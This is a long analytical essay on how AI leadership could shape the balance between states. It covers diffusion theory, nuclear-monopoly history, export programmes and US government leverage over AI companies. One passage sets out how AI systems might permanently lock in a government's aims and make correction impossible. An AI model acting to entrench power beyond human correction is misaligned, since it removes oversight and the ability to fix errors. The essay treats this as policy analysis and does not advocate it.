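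The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks people pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that states rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in many industries, throughout their economies. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in advanced chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts across American industry. The United States had trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could use both.

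Japan is Ding's most recent example. Its companies led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and Carl Benedikt Frey recalls in the IMF magazine F&D (2025) that many scholars and journalists expected Japan to overtake the United States. According to Ding, it did not because American businesses adopted computers more widely and American universities trained more people to work with them. Frey puts more weight on institutions, arguing that centralised bureaucracies are good at catching up with existing technology, while decentralised systems are better at inventing new technology.

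Ding's theory allows for long leads. American economic leadership has lasted more than a century, and he attributes much of it to the country's ability to spread technology, an ability other countries found hard to copy. On his account, China could match the best American model next year and still fall behind because its companies use AI less. The United States could also lose its lead while its companies still had the best models, if Chinese factories and hospitals made much more use of slightly worse ones.

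Ding and Davidson describe different kinds of diffusion. The leader's advantage shrinks when technology spreads to other countries and grows when it spreads through the leader's own economy. A leader would benefit most from rapid adoption at home and very little copying abroad, but this is difficult to achieve because products that millions of people use are hard to keep secret.

### The cost of staying ahead

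A state can also lose its position because it can no longer sustain it. The historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, apply this idea to AI in a *Foreign Affairs* essay of October 2026. According to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), they argue that empires tend to fall because defending what they hold uses up their money, the consent of the people they govern, or the loyalty of their elites. In their view, an outside enemy is seldom the only cause.

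Britain is their main cautionary example. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so superior that it made every other battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany then had to match only the new type of ship rather than a century of shipbuilding. 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of the essay's opening, adds that Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as it was starting to pay old-age pensions. After 1945, the debts of two world wars forced Britain to give up imperial assets.

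An AI leader could make the same kind of mistake by inventing something that rivals can copy cheaply. If a new training method needed only a hundredth of today's computing power, the United States would lose much of its advantage in chips. But *Dreadnought* did not end British naval supremacy by itself. Britain still had more modern battleships than Germany in 1914, and its empire survived for decades. The example is better evidence that a lead can become expensive to maintain than that one invention can destroy it.

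The three conclude from this history that a great power will struggle to pay for technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare at home all at once, which they call an "imperial trilemma". The United States spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024 and about $874 billion on defence, and on present trends interest payments will be twice the defence budget by around 2036. Large American technology companies have also committed over $600 billion of capital spending for 2026, roughly 2 per cent of the country's output. China plans to spend $295 billion over five years on a national network of data centres, and its local governments already have trillions of dollars of debt that does not appear in their budgets.

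The economist Andrew Watt thinks the essay exaggerates the problem of debt. A state that borrows in its own currency can always create the money to pay, so its debts don't burden it as heavily as foreign-currency debts can. He says that how a country uses its real resources matters more, such as whether it produces weapons or civilian goods. The trilemma still remains, because an engineer who builds data centres cannot build hospitals at the same time, and creating too much money causes inflation. But Watt's argument makes the comparison between interest and defence spending a weak predictor of decline.

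Fast growth would also shrink the leader's debts relative to its output. If the economy doubles and the government borrows nothing more, a debt equal to one year's output falls to half a year's output. In Davidson's scenario, where output might eventually double every year or faster, the leader's old debts would soon be trivial. Financial exhaustion is therefore most likely if AI is very expensive and only moderately useful.

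The leading state's citizens might refuse to keep paying for AI before the money ran out. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt point to opposition to data centres in Texas and Utah. In China, they see open-weight models as a danger to the Communist Party because users can modify them to avoid the party's control of information.

### What could make a lead permanent

Even a leader with 90 per cent of world output could eventually lose its lead. Once there was little left to discover, its growth would slow and others could catch up by copying. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the leader took 90 per cent of the energy available in the solar system, it would have nine times as much as everyone else combined, even after they had learned to build the same machines.

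It is unclear whether a country could take more than its share of world output this way. A state with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if other countries anticipated this and raced to claim the rest. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but it would restrain the leader only while other countries could still impose a serious penalty for breaking it.

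A short lead in software might not leave enough time to build all this. Davidson gives the example of a company with $1 trillion of machines and factories when everyone else has about $400 trillion. The company would overtake the rest of the world in nine months if its machines could double their number every month, but would need about nine years if they doubled every year. He first estimated a doubling time of around a year just after AGI. He later added that AI would be more powerful after a burst of rapid self-improvement, which makes faster doubling more plausible.

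Lock-in also requires the winning government to survive its own internal changes. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how AI might make this possible. A government could train AI systems to represent its aims in detail and store identical copies in many places. Comparing the copies would reveal any errors. If it was unclear what the founders would have wanted, later systems could restart an original copy and consult it. Finnveden and his co-authors think such an institution could last for millions of years, provided no outside power could disrupt it.

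An AI that outlived the ruler, carried out reforms and commanded robot soldiers could remove three causes of collapse that past hegemonies had no comparable way to prevent. Alexander the Great's empire broke up after he died because his generals fought over it. The Qing dynasty failed to industrialise or reform its bureaucracy in time. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to save the Soviet Union by force, but many soldiers and officials would not support them.

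AI would do less to stop factions inside the state from fighting for control. A government could reduce that risk by putting everything under one system, but then there would be nothing to correct a mistake in that system's aims.

Stopping diffusion permanently would also be much harder than slowing it. Britain banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, sailed for America and helped build a mill there from memory. An AI leader might be able to watch its engineers more closely than Britain watched Slater, but it would have to keep doing so in every company and country that used its technology. The surest way to avoid that task would be to shut down every rival programme by force, but the leader could attempt this safely only if it had already overcome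 nuclear deterrence.

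## How leading states have used past advantages, and who would share the gains from AI

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It could have tried to stop every rival programme by force but did not, and its conduct in those years is some of the best evidence about how a state might use a large lead in AI. But the monopoly was weaker than it looked. In mid-1948 the United States had about 50 bombs, none of them assembled, and around 30 aircraft able to carry them.

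### The Baruch Plan

The Truman administration first offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, on conditions. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own or run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to reactors. Any nationally run plant doing this work would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge whether its purpose was peaceful. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, added that punishment for violations must be certain and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

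The plan failed largely because the two sides could not agree on who would go first. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stockpile only once the authority was working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and go without a bomb while the Americans kept theirs. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse. States would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls later. He also refused to give up the veto, since Moscow could expect to lose most votes at the United Nations. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Moscow could still block it in the Security Council, and it went no further.

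Historians disagree about whether any version could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945 and probably wanted a bomb whatever the terms. An American promise was also worth little to him, because the United States would still have known how to build bombs after destroying its stock. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China has the same weakness.

### Preventive war, Berlin and Britain

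Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a realistic country would destroy the atomic weapons capacity of any state it did not fully trust. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Truman's government adopted neither idea, and in 1950 Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

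This supports the hopeful view that a democracy can hold back, but Truman also had military reasons for restraint. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee concluded that the bombing would neither force a surrender nor stop the Red Army from advancing into Western Europe. Truman therefore never had to turn down an easy victory. A state whose AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage would have that choice, and the events of 1945–49 do not show which option it would take.

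The monopoly also did not prevent a serious challenge. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, where more than two million people lived. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, and many people assumed they were carrying atomic bombs, but the planes were not equipped for them. An airlift of 2.3 million tons of supplies and a Western ban on trade with the Soviet zone did more than the bombers to end the blockade, which Stalin lifted in May 1949. Still, fear of the bomb may be one reason Soviet pilots did not shoot down the transport planes.

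Britain helped the United States build the atomic bomb but got little American help in building its own. When Congress ended most nuclear sharing in 1946, few members knew about the secret wartime agreements with Britain. The law denied Britain access without requiring anything of it, so it was not coercion. The next year, two leading senators learned that one of the agreements required British consent before the United States used the bomb, and they wanted Britain to give up that right before it received economic aid. In January 1948, Britain gave it up and also let the United States take all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years, in exchange for limited technical information.

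By then Britain had already decided to build its own bomb. It tested one in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share again. A European government deciding whether to pay for its own AI could conclude that an ally gets better terms once it can manage alone, though this took Britain 12 years.

### Whether nuclear states win more of their demands

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined compellent threats, which are meant to make another state act. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their later book, nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for states without nuclear weapons. Nuclear states succeeded 16 per cent of the time against targets that had no nuclear weapons.

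Of the 210 threats the book covers, nuclear states succeeded with only ten, which implies that they made about 50. With so few cases, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 per cent. The data therefore show no sign that nuclear weapons help much with compellence, but they don't establish that the weapons make it harder.

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat works best if the state making it could seize what it wants, or would suffer little from carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. They can destroy a province but not occupy it, and a state that used them over a minor dispute would suffer enormous political damage. *Nuclear Coercion in Myth and Reality*, the closing chapter of their book, concludes that coercive nuclear threats are extremely hard to make believable.

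Matthew Kroenig, however, found in the same January 2013 issue of *International Organization* that the side with more nuclear weapons tends to win crises. In a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, he says that this holds both among nuclear states and among all states. The two studies measure different outcomes, so their findings conflict less than they appear to. A state can win a crisis by successfully refusing a rival's demand, without compelling anyone to do anything.

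Success rates also don't measure how much each state demanded. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives an example in which strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 per cent, and each group succeeds half the time. The strong states then gain an average of 45 per cent and the weak ones 15 per cent. If nuclear weapons lead governments to demand more, they could give a real advantage that Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures don't show.

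Classifying the cases is difficult too. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the book, Beardsley questions whether some results depend on arbitrary decisions about which state was the challenger, using the Cuban missile crisis as an example. *Standoffs*, another chapter of the book, acknowledges that states have rarely made an explicit nuclear threat to back a demand, so in most of the 50 or so threats that nuclear states made, any nuclear threat was only implicit.

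Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that nuclear compellence succeeds 30 per cent of the time. They distinguish crises that a state could have avoided from threats that take it by surprise. A government that expects to lose will usually back down before a crisis starts, so the states that do enter one are fairly evenly matched, and the balance of weapons does not predict which will win. If a demand comes as a surprise, the weaker side had no chance to avoid the crisis, and a large nuclear advantage should help. Threats to cut off AI might often be of this second kind, because a country may have built its hospitals and tax offices around a foreign model years before any dispute begins.

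### How far AI resembles the bomb

Unlike nuclear weapons, which only destroy, AI also produces goods that the leading state wants to sell, and this gives that state a reason to share it. When the United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets with Britain in 1946, nobody lost sales. But an American AI company with customers in 100 countries loses money whenever the US government cuts some of them off, so it will lobby against such restrictions.

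But a state that sells something useful can also threaten to withhold it. Stopping a delivery of chips has far milder consequences for the leader than bombing a city, so the threat is easier to believe. AI therefore meets the second of Sechser and Fuhrmann's conditions much better than nuclear weapons do. A country that runs its banks on American AI should not be reassured by the poor record of nuclear threats. The useful things that the United States has supplied to other countries are better precedents.

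### The Marshall Plan and GPS

The United States provided Western Europe with about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1952, equal to roughly 5 per cent of American output in 1948. Most of it was grants, and Britain and France received the largest shares. Europeans spent much of the money on American goods, so American farmers and manufacturers gained as well.

Marshall Plan aid came with conditions. Each government had to work towards a balanced budget and lower trade barriers with its neighbours. It also had to set aside local currency equal to its grants, and needed American approval to spend it. Washington pressed recipients to stop selling strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, much as it now presses chip buyers over their ties to China. Some of these conditions probably helped the recipients. The economists Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen argue that the money was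 too small to explain Europe's recovery, and that the economic reforms attached to it did more.

The United States could not take back aid it had already spent, but it could withhold future payments. In December 1948, after Dutch troops attacked the newly declared Indonesian republic, it suspended aid for the Dutch East Indies. Early in 1949, senators threatened to end aid to the Netherlands as well. The Dutch gave up Indonesia in December 1949. Indonesian guerrillas and the United Nations had also put pressure on them, but the threat to end aid probably helped win a larger concession than any the United States gained from its atomic monopoly.

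The Global Positioning System (GPS) is much closer to a pure public good. The American military built it, and in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised to make it free for civilians. Anyone with a receiver can use the signal, an extra user costs nothing, and the American government asks for nothing in return. The United States has benefited too. The research institute RTI International estimated that GPS had brought American businesses $1.4 trillion in benefits by 2017.

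The United States made GPS free to use but kept control of it. Until May 2000 the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. It later bought satellites without this feature, but it can still jam the signal in a particular region. Russia, China and the European Union each paid for their own satellite systems to be sure that no other government could cut them off in a war.

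An open-weight model is like GPS in that the supplier charges nothing for another user. It is safer to rely on, because nobody can degrade a copy that someone has already downloaded, whereas the GPS signal can be degraded. AI sold through the cloud is more like Marshall Plan aid, which arrived in installments on terms the supplier could change.

### The White House estimate of the gains

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz gave the name "Great Divergence" to the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second one. The Council collects estimates of how much AI could raise output, usually over about ten years. Daron Acemoglu expects a gain of 0.9 to 1.6 per cent in the United States, while a study by Aldasoro and colleagues gives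 20 to 45 per cent. These estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human work. The Council excludes AGI from the paper's scope, so it leaves out the case in which countries would diverge most.

Alonso and colleagues estimate that AI will raise American output by between 4.7 and 19.5 per cent in the long run, depending on which workers it replaces. The gain is largest if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers. In that case, poor countries would fall further behind, because cheap labour is most of what they have to sell.

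The United States received $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, and China, in second place, received $9 billion. AI use is spread more widely. Americans account for 19 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic, and middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent, partly because many people there have no electricity. The Council suggests that poor countries might skip a stage by using AI on smartphones, as they skipped landlines.

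The Council of Economic Advisers does not settle whether a second divergence is coming, but it describes American policy as "establishing global dominance through technology exports". It also notes that the members of Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, have grown more than twice as fast as the G7 since late 2022. But the coalition began only in December 2025, after the period the Council measured, so joining it cannot have caused that growth.

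### What a ten-year delay could cost

A grantmaker who funds work on growth in developing countries has calculated what they would lose if AGI and robots transformed rich economies first. The calculation treats an economy as a collection of tasks that either people or machines can do:

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

In a model of automation, growth speeds up as machines do a larger share of tasks, because a shortage of workers holds the economy back less and each new machine adds more to output. In the model's central case, the leading economies take 15 years to automate fully and then grow by 18 per cent a year. Developing countries follow the same path ten years later.

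Poor countries would automate later mostly because their wages are lower. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves an employer in Seattle $15,000 a year if it replaces a worker who costs $65,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000, the same robot would cost the employer $48,000 more than the worker. Suppose the cost of a machine relative to a worker is ten times higher in a poor country than in a rich one, and machine costs halve every three years. The poor country would then automate a task 3 × log₂(10), or about ten, years after the rich one.

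After 25 years, this delay leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been. Most of the gap comes from compounding. If full automation adds 16 percentage points a year to growth, ten years of it multiply income by about 4.4, and a country that starts ten years late misses that increase. A five-year delay would leave its income at about 48 per cent of what it could have been.

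Shortening the delay by one year would be worth $42.6 trillion to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, with future income discounted at 4 per cent a year. That is about $7,900 each, nearly twice their current average annual income of $4,200. These sums measure the gains people would miss, but even with the full delay they would end up much richer than they are today.

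The calculation depends heavily on robots being able to do almost all physical work, from cooking to construction. If they cannot, countries with many young workers could specialise in jobs machines do badly, and the gap would be much smaller. Estimates for present-day AI are far lower. The International Monetary Fund's high-adoption scenario for sub-Saharan Africa gives a total gain of about 4 per cent over ten years.

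The delay could also be longer than ten years. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied the spread of 25 technologies across 139 countries and found that new ones now reach poor countries sooner than they used to. But the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has widened. Average income in Mali was roughly a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth now, although Malians can buy most of what the Industrial Revolution made possible.

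In this calculation, poor countries fall behind without any coercion, because machines are expensive, electricity is unreliable and labour is cheap. A leading state could therefore leave billions of people much poorer than they might have been by doing nothing, and a promise not to threaten them would not help. To prevent this, it would have to pay for power stations and lend money for machines, as the United States did in Europe after 1948.

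### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Under the programme, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete system, from chips and models to security and applications for schools or hospitals. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, the hardware should normally be at least 51 per cent American by value, and Chinese companies cannot take part. Each group must name a target market and the foreign competitors there, and has a stronger case if it could win a contract over a Chinese supplier. The programme is therefore likely to favour countries that China is also courting over those that most need help.

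Companies have submitted 78 applications to the programme, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, from the Chinese technology site ITHome, reports that the Commerce Department approved the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026. These groups get faster reviews of export licences, help from American officials in dealing with foreign governments, and priority for federal financing. The approvals are not sales, and neither announcement mentions a system that a foreign buyer has installed.

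Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the US AI exports programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. A data centre in a rich Gulf state, for example, would probably find American suppliers without it. Completed sales alone would therefore not prove that the programme had achieved much. The better test is whether it reaches buyers who could not otherwise pay. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* reports that the United States has announced some measures that might help, including financing through the World Bank and a technology corps within the Peace Corps.

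In a separate deal, Qatar accepted conditions in return for access to advanced American chips. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department agrees to authorise exports of up to 300,000 chips by the end of 2028, about one for every ten people in Qatar. American companies will operate up to 200,000 of them in data centres there, and Qatar's national AI company will get no more than 100,000. Qatar must control physical and remote access to the chips and check customers' identities. American officials will monitor compliance throughout, and because deliveries are spread over two years, they could withhold the remaining chips if they were dissatisfied.

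Other buyers are finding it harder to get American chips. The department announced the new licence rules for chips going to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries on the same day it approved the first 33 groups. It both promotes AI exports and decides who may have them. Allies fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" to force a diplomatic agreement, so the Atlantic Council recommends that they combine American technology with their own.

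### Gains from trade and gains that need permission

Some benefits of AI would reach other countries without anyone's permission. If AI makes fertiliser cheaper, a farmer in Malawi gains by buying it from any country that sells it. An American export ban would cost American sellers money, traders elsewhere could often get round it, and it couldn't affect fertiliser the farmer already had.

Trade can also do harm without ill intent. If automated factories in China and the United States can make shirts more cheaply than workers in Ethiopia, Ethiopia's garment industry will lose customers even with full access to AI. British cotton mills took customers from Indian handloom weavers in the same way in the nineteenth century, while Indian shoppers got cheaper cloth. Countries with copper or other materials that the new machines need would do better, though few people may work in their mines.

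Other benefits last only as long as the leading state allows them. A hospital that uses an American cloud model to read scans depends on the company and the US government for continued access. Suppose AI raises Kenya's income by 10 per cent, with seven percentage points from cheaper imports and new customers and three from American cloud services. Cutting off those services would immediately put the three points at risk, but the other seven would be much harder to take away.

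This balance would probably shift as Kenya automated its own farms and factories, because more of its income would depend on robots that need foreign models, software updates and chips. The faster a poor country catches up by using the leader's technology, the more it has to lose if the leader withdraws it. A government can reduce this risk by using models it can run on its own computers and by buying from both the United States and China, though buying from both works only while each is willing to sell to the other's customers.

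## How the United States government controls its AI firms

Private companies built the leading American models and own most of the chips that run them. The US government usually needs a company to cooperate if it wants to withhold AI from another country, use it in a war or give it away. The government's control over these companies could change the effects of American dominance on the rest of the world in three ways.

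Control over AI firms gives the state a way to coerce other countries. A president can credibly threaten to cut Brazil off from Claude and ChatGPT only with the power to make Anthropic and OpenAI stop serving Brazilians. The Commerce Department used this kind of power in June 2026, when it made Anthropic stop serving foreigners.

Government control can also remove a company's power to refuse. A company that won't build a surveillance system restrains its government a little, like a soldier who won't fire on a crowd. But companies can also refuse sensible requests, such as a request to hold back a dangerous model until someone has tested it. Removing the power to refuse can therefore do good or harm, depending on what the government wants.

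Whoever controls the companies also decides whether to sell, share or withhold the gains from AI. A company free of government control sells to almost anyone who can pay, but a government might reserve the best models for its military, offer them cheaply to allies, or restrict them to domestic use.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted the company to allow "all lawful use".

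The two sets of terms differ because American law permits a lot in both areas. Agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed profile of almost anyone. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires human judgement over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change that directive.

The Pentagon can reasonably argue that the elected government, rather than an unelected company like Anthropic, should decide how the armed forces may fight. A general also needs to know that a system will not refuse an order halfway through an operation.

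Before the talks broke down, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reportedly threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The act, a 1950 law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

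On 27 February 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. The same night, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It said its terms also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

Hegseth issued the formal decision on 3 March under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. He found that keeping Claude in military systems posed a significant supply chain risk, that national security required its removal, and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The ban on contractors could cost Anthropic more than the lost contract, because a company that designs parts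 for both fighter jets and airliners might find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether than to keep it out of only its military work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The law at issue in California defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit this definition, and set aside the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, and had no real basis to believe it would sabotage its model.

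The 2018 act has a broader definition, which applies if "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to do certain tasks, whatever its motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop Claude from doing work the military needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover restrictions enforced honestly and openly.

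The majority's reading could apply to every major AI developer, not only Anthropic, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to find that a specific restriction created a significant risk and that no milder measure would address it, but the court accepted both findings in Anthropic's case.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but other federal agencies can still use it under the ruling. Lin's decision against the other designation also stands. Anthropic said in September that it was considering seeking further review, and no later ruling appears to have become public by early December.

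The Pentagon penalized Anthropic for refusing to drop two restrictions but did not take away its power to refuse. Anthropic kept both restrictions and lost a customer. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which could have removed that power, shows only what he was willing to consider. The dispute also did not help Washington coerce foreign states, and the American military lost a model it was using in the war with Iran.

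One company's refusal does little to restrain a government that can go to a competitor. If five companies could do the same job and each independently had a 60 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refused would be about 8 per cent. Punishing the first company to refuse probably makes the others more willing to help, which would lower that chance further. A refusal would matter much more if one company were far ahead of the rest, but then the government would also have more reason to compel it.

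### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that OpenAI at first gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners and told the government who they were. IBTimes UK's *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed* quotes a memo in which Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this period.

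Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Under it, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Approving individual customers gives officials considerably more control than testing a model in advance.

Altman said that extensive testing was not a bad idea, but he disliked the government picking the customers. OpenAI complied, but warned that this degree of oversight should not become permanent because it would keep new models from developers, businesses, security professionals and foreign partners. The company had just seen what happened to Anthropic and had filed confidentially to go public, so it had good reason to avoid a fight. No public evidence shows how much these considerations affected its decision.

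In this case, the government helped decide who received an American model without publishing an order that anyone could challenge in court. It temporarily withheld the model from most customers despite OpenAI's objections. Officials could use a similar list of approved customers to coerce a foreign country. For example, they might approve German banks and reject Brazilian ones until Brazil dropped a tax on American companies.

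No published account suggests that officials did anything like this with GPT-5.6. They said they wanted to identify threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before the model spread. But neither the government nor OpenAI published the criteria for approving customers, so outsiders cannot check whether officials kept to that aim.

### Government stakes in AI firms

The government could also gain influence over AI companies by owning part of them. Trump raised the idea on 5 June 2026, and OpenAI has reportedly offered the government a 5 per cent stake.

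The main precedent is the chipmaker Intel, in which the government agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10 per cent for $8.9 billion. The money had already been awarded to Intel but not yet paid, mostly as grants for building factories. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 per cent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chipmaking business.

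A much smaller holding can give more control if it comes with special rights. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government received a single "golden share". The share pays no dividends, but it lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the company's headquarters or sending jobs abroad. A golden share in an AI company might let the president block the sale of a model to a particular country, which the government could not do with five per cent of OpenAI held on the same terms as its stake in Intel.

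Ordinary shares would mainly affect who receives the profits. If OpenAI paid out $10 billion a year, a 5 per cent stake would bring the Treasury $500 million, or about $1.50 for each American. People abroad would receive nothing. A much larger stake might make the government more reluctant to cut off foreign customers, because the Treasury would lose income. The stake would also give officials a financial reason to overlook safety problems.

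These proposals show that the White House and at least one leading company are willing to consider public ownership, but not how the government would use it.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor what their AI can do, work with outside auditors and create an independent committee to supervise the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

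The companies met administration officials again around the start of December. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), they promised to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. They want the committee that will assess their compliance with the accord to first meet by 31 January 2027. Until then, the accord shows only what they intend. The committee's value will depend on who appoints its members and whether it can publish findings that embarrass a company.

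A voluntary promise can still gain some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, possibly including one that advertised safety practices it had dropped. Federal agencies could also refuse to buy from companies that broke the accord.

In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Coordinating agencies does not in itself give Clayton the power to make a company release or withhold a model. The administration would still need an agency with legal authority, such as the Commerce Department,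 or the company's cooperation.

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's job as coordinating criminal and civil cases, recommending which ones to pursue, working with Clayton's group, and advising on guidance and legislation. Its targets include foreign states, international criminal organisations and companies that misuse AI. If it deters theft by foreign states, it will help Washington withhold American technology from them.

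The task force might also give the government more influence over American companies. It can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation involving AI, bring charges or settle a case. Senior officials would then know which AI companies were in legal trouble, and could offer leniency in return for cooperation. Nobody has reported this happening, and National Law Review says the task force's impact remains to be seen.

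### What Amodei and Altman proposed in November

Amodei and Altman each published an essay on 30 November about limits on AI. Only Amodei set out what a law should contain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives the details:

1. Developers would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them.
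2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to that of its employees.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to improve future ones.
5. The law would make it possible to block the training or use of a model whose capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards.

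The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. Even if training took no time, a company that waited 90 days after each model could complete only about four such steps a year. Anthropic plans to try its own 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26.

Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Amodei says no security incident caused the delay. Giving up at least six weeks in a close race is better evidence of his sincerity than an essay, but Anthropic can change its mind at any time.

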